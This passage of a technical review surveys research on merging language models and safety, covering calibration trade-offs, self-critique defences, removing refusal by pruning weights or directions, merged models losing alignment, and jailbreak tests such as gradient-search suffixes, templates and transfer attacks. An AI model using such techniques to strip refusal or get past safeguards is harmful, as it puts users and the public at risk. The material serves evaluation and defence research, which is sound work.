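Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Alignment training tends to make models overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that alignment raised the average confidence of Gemma-3 models on a set of hard science questions from around 40% to over 90%, although their accuracy barely changed.

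Hu and colleagues merged aligned models with their own pretrained versions. A merging coefficient of λ = 0 gives the pretrained model and λ = 1 the aligned one. They mostly used SLERP, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but linear averaging gave almost the same results. For Gemma-3-12B they report:

| Model | Knowledge test (%) | Calibration error | Instruction-following (%) | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) |
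|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Merge, λ = 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| Merge, λ = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Aligned | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

The equal merge was more accurate than either parent on the knowledge test and had half the aligned model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues found merge ratios with similar benefits in the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The accuracy gains grew with model size, to more than four percentage points in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models.

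The paper describes these merges as better than the aligned model in both accuracy and calibration, which is true when both are measured on the same test. But the equal merge followed instructions far less reliably, and its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 43.0%. Llama-3.1-8B lost even more with a merge only slightly away from the aligned model. At λ = 0.9, its calibration error on a reasoning test fell from 0.20 to 0.07, but its instruction-following score dropped from 73.0% to 39.2%.

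Hu and colleagues tested safety with ToxiGen, which measures toxicity, and WMDP, which measures how many questions about hazardous knowledge a model answers correctly. They acknowledge that merging can weaken safety training but argue that the pretrained model is a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, so a merge that is at least as safe adds no new risk. They state that none of their merges was less safe than the pretrained model.

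Their own figures contradict this. All nine merges of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the pretrained model's 60.3. On WMDP, all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges showed more hazardous knowledge than either parent. This is unsurprising because the merges also did better on ordinary knowledge questions. The gaps are at most 2.6 points, and some may be due to chance. Still, the arithmetic of merging doesn't keep a merged model's behaviour between that of its parents, so evidence for a floor would have to come from measurements, and these measurements don't show one.

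The comparison in this argument is also the wrong one for a developer who plans to deploy the merged model, because that model would replace the aligned one. At λ = 0.9, Gemma had already lost about two thirds of what alignment had added to its ToxiGen score, and Qwen had lost all of it.

A merge could be more dangerous than either parent. The pretrained Gemma model rarely follows instructions, which makes it less useful to someone with bad intentions. The merge at λ = 0.9 follows instructions almost as well as the aligned model but scores much closer to the pretrained one on ToxiGen. The danger depends on whether the merge still refuses harmful requests, which neither test measures. The floor argument is strongest for a skilled attacker who already has the pretrained weights and could fine-tune them for any purpose, because a merge probably offers that person little that is new.

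### Merging in a critic

An early result suggests that merging can also help less directly, by making a model better at correcting itself. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Gallego, 2024) builds on a known defence in which the model writes an answer, criticises it for harmful content and then rewrites it. Gallego averaged each of two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, in equal parts with a version of Prometheus, a critic model fine-tuned from the same family to judge answers against set criteria.

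The attack success rates were:

| Set-up | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no defence | 91% | 70% |
| Original model with self-critique | 79% | 10% |
| Original model with a separate critic | 54% | 4% |
| Merged model, no self-critique | 88% | 79% |
| Merged model with self-critique | 21% | 0% |

Merging by itself did almost nothing for Mistral and made Mixtral more vulnerable. It helped only when the merged model also criticised and rewrote its own answers. The merged model then did better than the original model with a separate critic and needed only one model in memory, though it still generated three texts for every request.

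Mistral may have improved partly because merging with the critic made it a stronger model overall, as its score on school mathematics problems also rose from 14% to 35%. But Mixtral's general scores hardly changed, and the success rate of attacks on it still fell from 10% to zero.

The attacks were weak by current standards. Gallego prefixed harmful instructions from AdvBench with jailbreak prompts from internet forums. These prompts were fixed and had been written for ordinary chatbots, not for a system that rewrites its own answers. An adaptive attacker could look for prompts that also mislead the critique, but Gallego didn't test such an attack or gradient search. Llama Guard 2 was the only judge. The study also didn't measure over-refusal, which is a concern because the critique step asks the model how its answer is harmful, not whether it is.

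To avoid generating three texts each time, Gallego fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter models on 468 harmful instructions to prefer their rewritten answers to the original ones. This cut the attacks' success rate to 2% for both the original and the merged Mistral. With kinds of forum prompts that were not in the training, the rate was 6% for the original model and 2% for the merged one. With a simple attack that shows the model one example of a harmful answer, it was 10% for the original and 2% for the merged model. Most of the protection at this stage came from the training, and merging added a little.

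### When merged models produce broken text

Nearly all the results above are scores on benchmarks, many of which need only a short answer or a choice between options. A model can do well on these and still write badly. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, found that merging for alignment can make parts of a model's text degenerate even when its overall performance seems to improve. They tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the problem is not confined to the small models typical of this field.

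Qing and colleagues studied extrapolation as well as ordinary merging. Extrapolation sets λ above 1, going past the aligned model in the hope of further increasing alignment. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B and its pretrained version, and the model got steadily worse as λ increased. Its instruction-following score was 75% at λ = 1.1, 59% at 1.5 and 10% at 2.0, where it solved almost none of the hard mathematics problems.

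Degeneration can also make a merged model look safer than it is, because a judge may count a compliant answer that breaks down partway as harmless. Ordinary capability scores may not reflect degeneration, so a developer should also read a sample of long answers from the merged model and its parents, including answers to harmful requests.

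## When does merging weaken safety?

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues used several popular methods to merge aligned models with poorly aligned specialists. They gave the merged models a fixed set of harmful prompts and had Llama Guard label the answers. The merged models gained the specialists' skills, as intended, but also their misalignment. Hammoud and colleagues proposed adding synthetic safety data to the merging process, so that alignment is treated as another skill to carry over.

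Later work has confirmed the basic result and helped explain why merging weakens safety. Donors, the models whose task vectors a developer adds to the base, vary widely in how much they weaken safety, and some don't weaken it at all. Much also depends on how well aligned the base was before merging. Hammoud and colleagues' test was static, so it could not reveal weaknesses that only a jailbreak exposes.

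### Refusal depends on few weights

Merging can damage refusal while leaving other abilities mostly intact, partly because refusal seems to depend on a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, for weights that matter for refusal and little else. They gave each weight w a score:

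importance = average of |w × ∂loss/∂w|

The score estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues calculated it once on refusals of harmful requests and again on ordinary helpful answers. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Setting the remaining weights to zero, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact 7-billion-parameter model, but this loss is larger than it looks because guessing would score about 38%. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring refusal weights, including the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing, which suggests that many of the weights that matter for refusing also matter for other tasks.

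A second method, which removes directions (combinations of a layer's outputs) instead of individual weights, did less damage to other abilities. Removing six of the 4,096 directions in each weight matrix left accuracy at 58%, but the model then complied with 71% of plain harmful requests, and with 97% when strings from a gradient search were added. Wei and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching, so gibberish counted as a successful attack, but a model that keeps all its accuracy is probably not producing much gibberish.

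Ma and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, a later model. They compared the aligned model with a refusal-removed copy and identified the direction in which the two differed most in each layer. Removing that one direction raised the attack success rate on plain requests from 20% to 64%, while scores for school mathematics and general knowledge each dropped by only one point.

A donor whose task vector lies along these few directions could therefore destroy refusal in a merge. To find such donors, Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each task vector τ lies along the safety directions:

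share = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²

Here ‖τ‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the vector, and P keeps only the part of it along the safety directions. The share was 0.99 for the refusal-removed model, as expected, because Ma and colleagues had used that model to find the directions. It was about 0.001 for models specialized in mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law.

Two other donors weakened refusal without much use of these directions. One was a copy of Qwen fine-tuned on general instructions. Its share was 0.034, but merging it into the original at λ = 0.6 raised the attack success rate from 20% to 28%. The other was a copy trained to stop refusing, rather than edited to remove the refusal direction. Its share was about 0.001, but merging it raised the rate to 47%. A low share is therefore poor evidence that a donor is safe.

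Wei and colleagues saw the same problem in fine-tuning. They froze the weights that scored highest for refusal and trained the rest of Llama-2-7B-Chat on a few ordinary instructions. After 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with two thirds of the weights frozen. Refusal seems to need a small set of weights, but changes elsewhere can bypass them, so a developer can't show that a merge is safe just by checking that it preserved those weights.

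### Subtracting alignment by accident

Anyone who can add alignment by arithmetic can also remove it, as Song and Zheng point out. Let a be the alignment vector, the difference between an aligned model's weights and those of its pretrained version. Subtracting a from the aligned model gives back the pretrained one. Nobody is likely to do that by mistake, but a merge can easily subtract part of a. A weighted average of the two models is:

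λθ_aligned + (1 − λ)θ_pretrained = θ_aligned − (1 − λ)a

The merges that Hu and colleagues made to improve calibration also weakened safety. As the pretrained model's share of the merge grew, scores on a toxicity test fell until they levelled off near the pretrained model's own score.

A specialist can cause the same subtraction. Suppose a developer averages an aligned model with a mathematics model that somebody trained from the pretrained version, so that θ_maths = θ_pretrained + m. The result is:

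½θ_aligned + ½θ_maths = θ_aligned + ½m − ½a

The merge loses half of the alignment vector because the mathematics model never had alignment training, even though nobody trained it to be unsafe. If the mathematics model had started from the aligned model, the average would be θ_aligned + ½m, which keeps the full alignment vector.

The developer can also avoid the subtraction by calculating m, the change from the pretrained version, and adding only that to the aligned model. The mathematics changes might still interfere with refusal, but the merge would no longer automatically remove alignment. Before merging a public model, it therefore helps to know which version its makers started from.

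### When one task vector is much larger

With several donors, the result also depends on the relative size of their task vectors. The clearest evidence comes from Choudhary and colleagues, whose merges of two safety specialists contained no deliberately unsafe model. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, using about 9,000 examples. They trained another to refuse jailbreak prompts, using about 262,000. They then merged the two in equal parts:

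| Model | Harm level correct (%) | Jailbreak prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merges kept most of the refusal specialist's resistance to jailbreaks but lost nearly all of the ability to grade harm. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time, so scores near zero suggest that most answers contained no usable grade. The merged models may have lost the tendency to give a grade more than the knowledge needed to choose one. The grading specialist's 0.8% refusal rate may also make it look less safe than it is, because responding to a jailbreak prompt with a grade is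 harmless but doesn't count as a refusal.

The two task vectors did not pull in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues measured their cosine similarity:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The refusal and grading vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they were nearly at right angles. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector.

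Even when two vectors are at right angles, they have opposite signs at many individual weights. At each of these weights, TIES keeps the sign with the larger total change, which was the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of cases. Linear averaging halves both vectors without selecting a sign, but a small change can still be outweighed by a much larger one.

To test whether size was the cause, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced the number of large changes in its task vector. With DARE-TIES, the outcome reversed. Grading accuracy rose from 0.8% to 20.0%, and the merge refused 29.2% of jailbreak prompts, about the same as the base model. Grading did not recover with the other methods, and with linear averaging its accuracy fell from 12.7% to 10.5%.

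Choudhary and colleagues take the rerun as causal evidence that size matters. It supports that explanation for DARE-TIES, but for linear averaging it points to another cause. Halving the grading specialist's changes may be enough to destroy its grading skill, whatever else is in the merge. Averaging that specialist with the base model alone would test this. The retrained refusal specialist was also weaker, refusing 77.0% of jailbreak prompts on its own, so the rerun changed two things at once.

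The size of a task vector may also explain why the choice of merging method matters more in some studies than in others. Ma and colleagues compared four methods and found that the attack success rate on plain requests differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points between them. But they added one donor at a time, so no other task vector could outweigh that donor's. When several donors are merged, a method that favours large changes will favour the donor whose training changed the weights most, which could as easily be an unsafe model as a safe one.

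The merges in the table refused 81% to 85% of jailbreak prompts, against 29% for the base model, so they would look good in a test that used only harmful prompts. But they also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, against 7% for the base. They still refused harmful requests but had lost the ability to judge how harmful a request was. Even so, every merge refused jailbreak prompts at least three times as often as harmless ones. A developer who needs a model to judge degrees of risk, for example to moderate content, could lose that ability in a merge and see only an improvement in refusal.

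Inspecting a merged model's internals would not necessarily reveal that it had lost an ability. Choudhary and colleagues identified the attention heads each specialist needed for its task. These heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. The merged models still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads the grading specialist had needed, but none could grade reliably. These results all come from a single 1-billion-parameter model.

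### Safety as one skill among five

Developers who merge models usually want several skills at once, and refusal is only one of them. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *MergeBench* with four pretrained Llama and Gemma models, of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. From each of these eight base models, they trained specialists in instruction-following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, then merged the five with each of eight methods, one of them in two versions.

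Their summary score compares the merged model with the specialist for each skill:

retention = (1/n) Σ (merged model's score on skill i) / (specialist's score on skill i)

The best method for each base retained 77% and 81% on the small pretrained models, 92% and 93% on the larger pretrained models, and from 92% to 107% on the instruction-tuned models. He and colleagues suggest that specialists made from an instruction-tuned base stay closer together because they share more of their training. Another likely reason for the higher retention is that such a base already has some of each skill, including refusal, so a merge can score well without taking much from the specialists.

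Localize-and-Stitch, which learns which weights matter for each skill and copies only those into the base model, retained the most overall, at 89.7%. Task arithmetic retained 87.2%, TIES 84.8%, and linear averaging and DARE 83.1% each. The gaps between methods were often wider for a single base model. With the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, for example, DARE retained 78.7% and Localize-and-Stitch 91.7%.

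These figures are averages over all five skills, and He and colleagues do not report retention for safety separately. A merge that matched four specialists but kept only half of the safety specialist's score would still average 90%. The best merges of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B averaged more than 100%, so they must have beaten some of the specialists, but those gains could hide a loss on another skill.

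Three of the four safety tests count refusals, so a model that refuses too much could also score well on them. The fourth, XSTest, partly offsets this by including harmless prompts that sound dangerous. MergeBench's tests of what the base model forgets cover knowledge, reading and translation, but not whether the merged model keeps the refusals of an aligned base model.

The conditions also favoured safety more than a typical public merge would. He and colleagues trained the safety specialists on about 348,000 examples, compared with about 6,000 for the multilingual ones. If more training data produces larger task vectors, as it did for Choudhary and colleagues, the safety changes had a good chance of surviving. He and colleagues also used a safety test, among others, to choose settings for the methods that need tuning. MergeBench is therefore good evidence that merging can retain a mix of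 skills, but much weaker evidence about whether refusal is one of them.

### Which combinations lose safety

A well-aligned base model usually still refuses plain harmful requests after it is merged with safe donors. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five task-specific models built on aligned Llama-2 bases. The original models complied with none of the AdvBench requests, and the merged models complied with almost none. This rules out only a large loss of alignment, because a model that has lost some alignment can still refuse such blunt requests. Ma and colleagues used a more varied set of requests and found that a mathematics donor did not weaken refusal in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B at any coefficient they tried.

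Harmless training data does not guarantee that a donor model is safe to merge. The Qwen copy that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions made the merged model less safe. Testing the donor's own behaviour is a better check, but it can also miss problems. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates that a contributor can prepare models that pass safety checks on their own but become unsafe once merged.

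Merging an unsafe donor into a well-aligned base weakens the base's refusal of harmful requests, by an amount that depends largely on the donor's share of the merge. When Ma and colleagues used the refusal-removed donor, the attack success rate on plain requests for Qwen2.5-7B rose roughly in proportion to the merging coefficient λ, from 20% to 26% at λ = 0.2, 46% at λ = 0.6 and 61% at λ = 1. An unsafe donor therefore need not do much harm if its share is small, though even the smallest share they tried did some.

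Labels are a poor guide to which donors are unsafe. Ma and colleagues also tried another public model, edited to remove refusal. By itself, it answered 21% of plain harmful requests, hardly more than the aligned base, and merging it did no measurable harm. They note that testing a donor directly detects problems better than their measure of safety directions does. Direct testing takes a set of harmful prompts and some computing time, and is well worth doing to avoid releasing an unsafe merge.

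A weakly aligned base may lose safety with any donor. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 answered 48% of plain harmful requests before merging and 51% to 65% afterwards, and the mathematics donor did nearly as much harm as the refusal-removed one. Ma and colleagues conclude that even a harmless merge makes a weakly aligned model less safe. They tested only one such base, and the smallest increase could be due to chance. A model that answers about half of plain harmful requests is already unsafe before merging, and choosing better donors won't make it safe.

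## Do merged models that refuse plain harmful requests also resist jailbreaks?

Many merged models that refuse plain harmful requests do not resist jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues tested merged models that answered fewer than 20% of plain harmful requests. When the requests were placed inside fixed jailbreak templates, some of these models gave harmful answers to 60% to 76% of the requests, while others were much more resistant. In most cases the base model already had the same weakness, so merging did not introduce it.

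### How SkillSafe-Bench works

For the main part of their benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models, one for each combination of three bases, two donors, four merging methods and five values of the merging coefficient λ, from 0.2 to 1. The bases were the aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. For each base, one donor was a copy they had fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and the other was a public copy with refusal removed. The methods were linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES.

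Every merge received 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, and a set of school mathematics problems to check that it still worked.

Ma and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-search attack, against the three unmerged bases and 18 merges made with task arithmetic. They used a random 50 of the 400 requests because attacking one model with 50 requests took about three hours, even with a limit of 100 search steps. As in their other tests, they counted an answer as harmful only if both judges flagged it.

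### Results on plain requests

These are the shares of plain requests that got a harmful answer at λ = 1, averaged over the four merging methods:

| Base model | Unmerged | With mathematics donor | With refusal-removed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 11% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 65% | 64% |

The choice of donor changed the result by about 50 percentage points on Qwen and 46 on Llama, far more than the choice of method did. The donor made almost no difference on Mistral.

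The mathematics donor seems to have made Qwen and Llama safer, but Ma and colleagues attribute most of this gain to how they scored requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench's official check counts such a request as successful only if the answer reproduces the protected text nearly word for word. Ma and colleagues instead used their two language-model judges, which probably also flagged failed attempts to reproduce the text. The judges flagged 21% of the copyright answers from the unmerged models and the mathematics merges, but the official check flagged none of them.

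Copyright requests alone could explain the apparent gain. A fall from 20% to 10% is a difference of 40 answers, and 100 of the 400 requests ask for copyrighted text. A developer who relied on the original scores might conclude that mathematics training improves safety, when it may only have made the model less likely to attempt song lyrics or passages from books.

Ma and colleagues later merged a mathematics donor into a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and the rate on plain requests rose from 8% to 14%. With 400 requests, a rise of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Although 14% is still low, this result is an exception to their conclusion that a strongly aligned base stays aligned when merged with a harmless donor.

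### Results under gradient search

The next table gives results for merges at λ = 0.6. Each cell shows the rate for the 50 plain requests, followed by the rate for the same requests under GCG.

| Base model | Unmerged | With mathematics donor | With refusal-removed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% → 48% | 10% → 28% | 52% → 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% → 22% | 6% → 12% | 30% → 34% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% → 50% | 64% → 54% | 58% → 68% |

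On plain requests, the Qwen and Llama mathematics merges look about equally safe. GCG raised the rate to 28% for the Qwen merge but only to 12% for the Llama merge. Across the seven Llama versions that Ma and colleagues attacked, the rate rose by an average of two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Fifty requests are few, but the results can be compared request by request. Ma and colleagues report that eight requests that had failed against the Qwen mathematics merge as plain prompts succeeded with GCG, and that none changed in the other direction. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided result would be:

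p = 2 × (½)⁸ ≈ 0.008

The rates in the table imply nine such requests, which would make chance an even less likely explanation. The result is stronger without the copyright requests. Across the three Qwen mathematics merges, the average increase under GCG was 17 points on all 50 requests and 25 points on the 37 unrelated to copyright.

Ma and colleagues tested whether GCG's success rate was lower for Llama only because the search stopped too soon. When they gave GCG 500 steps instead of 100 against the mathematics merges, the rate rose to 40% for Qwen and stayed at 12% for Llama.

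In a few cases GCG drew fewer harmful answers than the plain request. The Mistral mathematics merge answered 64% of the plain requests harmfully but only 54% with GCG's added strings, perhaps because the strings confused a model that would have complied anyway. A real attacker would try the plain request first, so the higher figure better measures the risk.

### Results with fixed templates

In the benchmark's most successful attack, which was also one of the simplest, Ma and colleagues sent each request to the model six times, once unchanged and five times inside published jailbreak templates. Software then kept the answer with the fewest signs of refusal, and the judges scored it. The Qwen2.5-7B mathematics merges gave harmful answers to 66% to 76% of requests, and the Llama merges to 22% to 24%.

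Two effective templates produced these rates, not the advantage that six attempts give an attacker over one. On the Qwen mathematics merge at λ = 0.6, one template alone succeeded on 74% of requests and another on 62%. The other four versions, including the unchanged request, succeeded on 6% to 14%. The rate for all six attempts together was 70%, slightly below the best template's rate, because the software didn't always keep the most harmful answer.

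The results show that testing only plain requests is inadequate. Ma and colleagues present them as a case for adaptive testing, but the jailbreak templates are fixed and don't adapt to the model's responses, as a footnote in their paper acknowledges. A developer could have found the weakness in Qwen's merges with almost no effort, using a static test that included one good template.

Tests with fixed templates can also miss weaknesses. On Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, one of three additional base models that Ma and colleagues tried, the mathematics merge gave harmful answers to 14% of requests with templates and 32% with GCG. The merge of Google's Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 60% with templates and 4% with GCG. Ma and colleagues classify Phi as robust and Gemma as fragile because they rank these models by the template results, but ranking them by GCG would reverse the order.

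They also tried PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. It succeeded on 16% of requests against Qwen and 8% against Llama. The other attacks also succeeded more often against Qwen, but the difference here is only four requests out of 50, and the attacking model was small.

### How much of the weakness merging caused

The unmerged bases show which weaknesses existed before merging. Each cell below gives the rate for the 400 plain requests, then the rate for 50 requests with templates. All merges used λ = 0.6.

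| Base model | Unmerged | With mathematics donor | With refusal-removed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% → 64% | 2% → 60% | 14% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 76% | 10% → 70% | 46% → 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% → 54% | 14% → 70% | 28% → 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% → 16% | 14% → 14% | 42% → 72% |

The merged versions of Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B inherited their weakness to jailbreak templates from their base models. Base Gemma had the lowest rate of complying with plain harmful requests of the six bases in the study, but templates worked on it 64% of the time. The rate for its mathematics merge was 60%, a difference of two requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 76% before merging and 70% after.

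The GCG results show the same pattern for the first two bases. The unmerged Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 48% and the unmerged Llama 22%, each higher than all of its mathematics merges. The merges were probably no more robust than their bases, since the copyright scoring that lowered their rates on plain requests would have lowered their GCG rates too. But there is no evidence in these figures that adding mathematics made either model easier to attack.

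The mathematics merge did noticeably worse than its base with templates only on Qwen2.5-14B, where the merge scored 70% and the base 54%, a difference of eight requests. The 95% intervals overlap, at about 56% to 81% for the merge and 40% to 67% for the base, and under GCG the merge did better, with 10% against the base's 20%. Merging may have weakened this model, but confirming that would require a test on more requests.

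Phi-4-mini is the clearest case of damage from merging. It resisted the templates before merging and after merging with the mathematics donor, but merging with the refusal-removed donor raised the rate from 16% to 72%. That type of donor made no clear difference to Gemma or Qwen2.5-7B under templates, presumably because those models already had little resistance. Testing Phi on plain requests would have revealed a problem, since the rate on them rose from 12% to 42%.

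If the base and the merge both fail under attack, choosing another donor or merging method won't help much. Ma and colleagues' repair method, SubSafe-Merge, restored a damaged Qwen merge to the base's level on plain requests but left it at 76% under templates, the same as the unmerged base.

### What the benchmark can establish

Before running the study, Ma and colleagues planned to report a uniform gap between plain and adaptive results as their main finding if the average gap exceeded 15 points and its confidence interval excluded 10. The gap was large on some base models and close to zero on others, so they dropped that claim. They instead report that results on plain requests do not predict robustness, and they disclose that this departs from their plan. They also corrected an earlier, unrepresentative choice of requests that had inflated the gap to about 25 points.

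The new claim came from the same data that ruled out the old one, so it needs testing on other models. Gemma is a counterexample to the assumption that models that rarely comply with plain harmful requests will always resist jailbreaks. But six base models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between results on plain requests and results on jailbreaks.

Ma and colleagues go further and write that a low rate on plain requests "tells us nothing about adaptive safety". But a high rate is informative, since plain requests alone were enough to show that Mistral was unsafe. Testing with plain requests is therefore an easy way to reject bad merges, but passing the test isn't enough to approve a merge.

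The study is also limited to two kinds of donor in the main grid, bases of at most 14 billion parameters, and 50 requests for most attacks. Ma and colleagues did not correct for comparing 21 models under GCG, which increases the chance that some differences are accidental. Their predictions from the weights of how much a merge would weaken a model under attack did no better than chance, and they found nothing in the weights that distinguished fragile bases from robust ones.

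### One attack against many merges

In the GCG tests, the attacker had the merged model's weights. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* considers an attacker who knows only the target's base model, not which fine-tuned models the developer merged, by what method, or in what proportions. The attacker creates merged models as stand-ins for the target, then searches for added text (a suffix) that works even on the most resistant stand-ins.

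The researchers started from six aligned chat models and fine-tuned five copies of each, two on general instructions, two on coding and one on mathematics. They merged three of the copies to make stand-ins and the other two to make the target, and repeated this for all ten possible pairs. The transfer success rate is the attack success rate averaged over the targets:

| Base model | Transfer success rate |
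|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 61% |
| Llama-2-7B | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% |
| Gemma-7B | 75% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 89% |

For plain harmful requests, the main results give a rate of 0% on every base.

The title somewhat overstates the result. The search produces a separate suffix for each harmful request, so "single" means that one suffix should work on many models. But each target pair had its own set of stand-ins, and so its own suffixes. The experiment shows for ten merges that an attack can transfer to a merge the attacker has never seen, but not that one suffix works on all ten.

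Transfer hardly depended on how the developer merged the models. The stand-ins always used task arithmetic, but the success rate on Llama-2-7B stayed between 58% and 68% across six merging methods. Compressing the merged weights to lower numerical precision also made little difference. The choice of fine-tuned models mattered more. Averaged over four methods, the success rate ranged from 44% when the mathematics model was merged with one of the coding models to 76% when it was merged with a general model.

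Safety-aware merging, Hammoud and colleagues' method of accounting for safety when setting the coefficients, lowered the attack's success rate by 2 to 4 points on the three bases where the researchers tried it. The method was designed to limit the influence of unsafe donors, and these merges contained none, so it had little to correct. Fine-tuning the merged models to refuse 1,000 prompts produced by the attack worked better, reducing the success rate to between 16% and 21%. The researchers did not rerun the attack's suffix search against the retrained models.

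Two annotators read 50 of the Llama-2-7B merge's answers that the automatic judge had counted as harmful. They found specific, usable harmful content in 34 and vague or incomplete content in 16. If that sample is typical, the 66% success rate for Llama-2-7B means that about 45% of requests got a usable harmful answer.

The newest of the six models, Llama-3-8B, came out in April 2024, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Developers have since made some models much harder to jailbreak, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current models would do. The question of whether merged models share their base model's weaknesses is less tied to one generation of models.

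### Does merging create the weakness?

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* gives conflicting explanations for why merged models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. Its main text attributes the weakness to the shared base model and argues that merging exposes it. One appendix says the weakness is inherited rather than caused by damage from merging, but the next appendix concludes that it "primarily arises from the model merging process".

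The evidence for that last conclusion is that the attack succeeded on 27% to 51% of requests against unmerged fine-tuned models, compared with 61% to 89% against merged ones. But the attack used merged models as stand-ins, so it may work best on models that resemble them.

Another appendix supports this simpler explanation. In the main comparison, only the new attack used merged stand-ins, while most of the older attacks used just the original base model. The researchers later tested three older attacks with the same kind of stand-ins and a similar amount of computing. Attacks evidently succeed more often on merges when they are developed on merges. GCG's success rate rose from 21% to 34% on Llama-2-7B merges, from 17% to 22% on Llama-3-8B merges and from 20% to 48% on Qwen-7B merges.

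In this fairer comparison, the new attack still beat the best of the three older attacks by 24 points on Llama-2-7B, 38 on Llama-3-8B and 16 on Qwen-7B, although the paper gives the range as 24 to 48. The lead on Llama-3-8B would probably have been smaller if the comparison had included another older attack, SCAV. With only the original base model to work from, SCAV had succeeded on 40% of requests against Llama-3-8B merges, ten points more than any of the three older attacks did in the rerun.

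A companion study makes it possible to test the causal claim more directly. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, fine-tuned the same six bases on the same five data sets, along with two other bases, and attacked the fine-tuned models without merging them. Their attack is closely related to the one for merges but uses fine-tuned copies as stand-ins. The table compares the two studies:

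| Base model | Merges, attack built for merges | Fine-tuned models, attack built for merges | Fine-tuned models, attack built for fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66% | 38% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B | 61% | 32% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 89% | 49% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 42% | 71% |
| Gemma-7B | 75% | 35% | 67% |

With suitable stand-ins, the unmerged models were about as easy to attack as the merges. They did worse on three bases, better on two, and practically the same on DeepSeek-7B. The low figures in the middle column are therefore due more to the attack than to merging.

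The two attacks aren't identical, so some of the agreement could be coincidence. The older attacks allow a cleaner comparison because both studies developed them on the same original models with the same settings. Averaged over the six bases, GCG succeeded on 18.1% of requests against merges and 17.6% against unmerged fine-tuned models, and SCAV succeeded on 46.1% and 44.0%. On four other attacks, merges were also never more than about two points worse. Tan and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, which counts a success only if the prompt also works on the base model, so the true differences may be even smaller.

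Together, these results are good evidence that merging itself added little or nothing to the weakness. However, all the fine-tuned models had only short, gentle training on harmless data, and merges of models that differ more from their base models could behave differently.

### What a merge inherits

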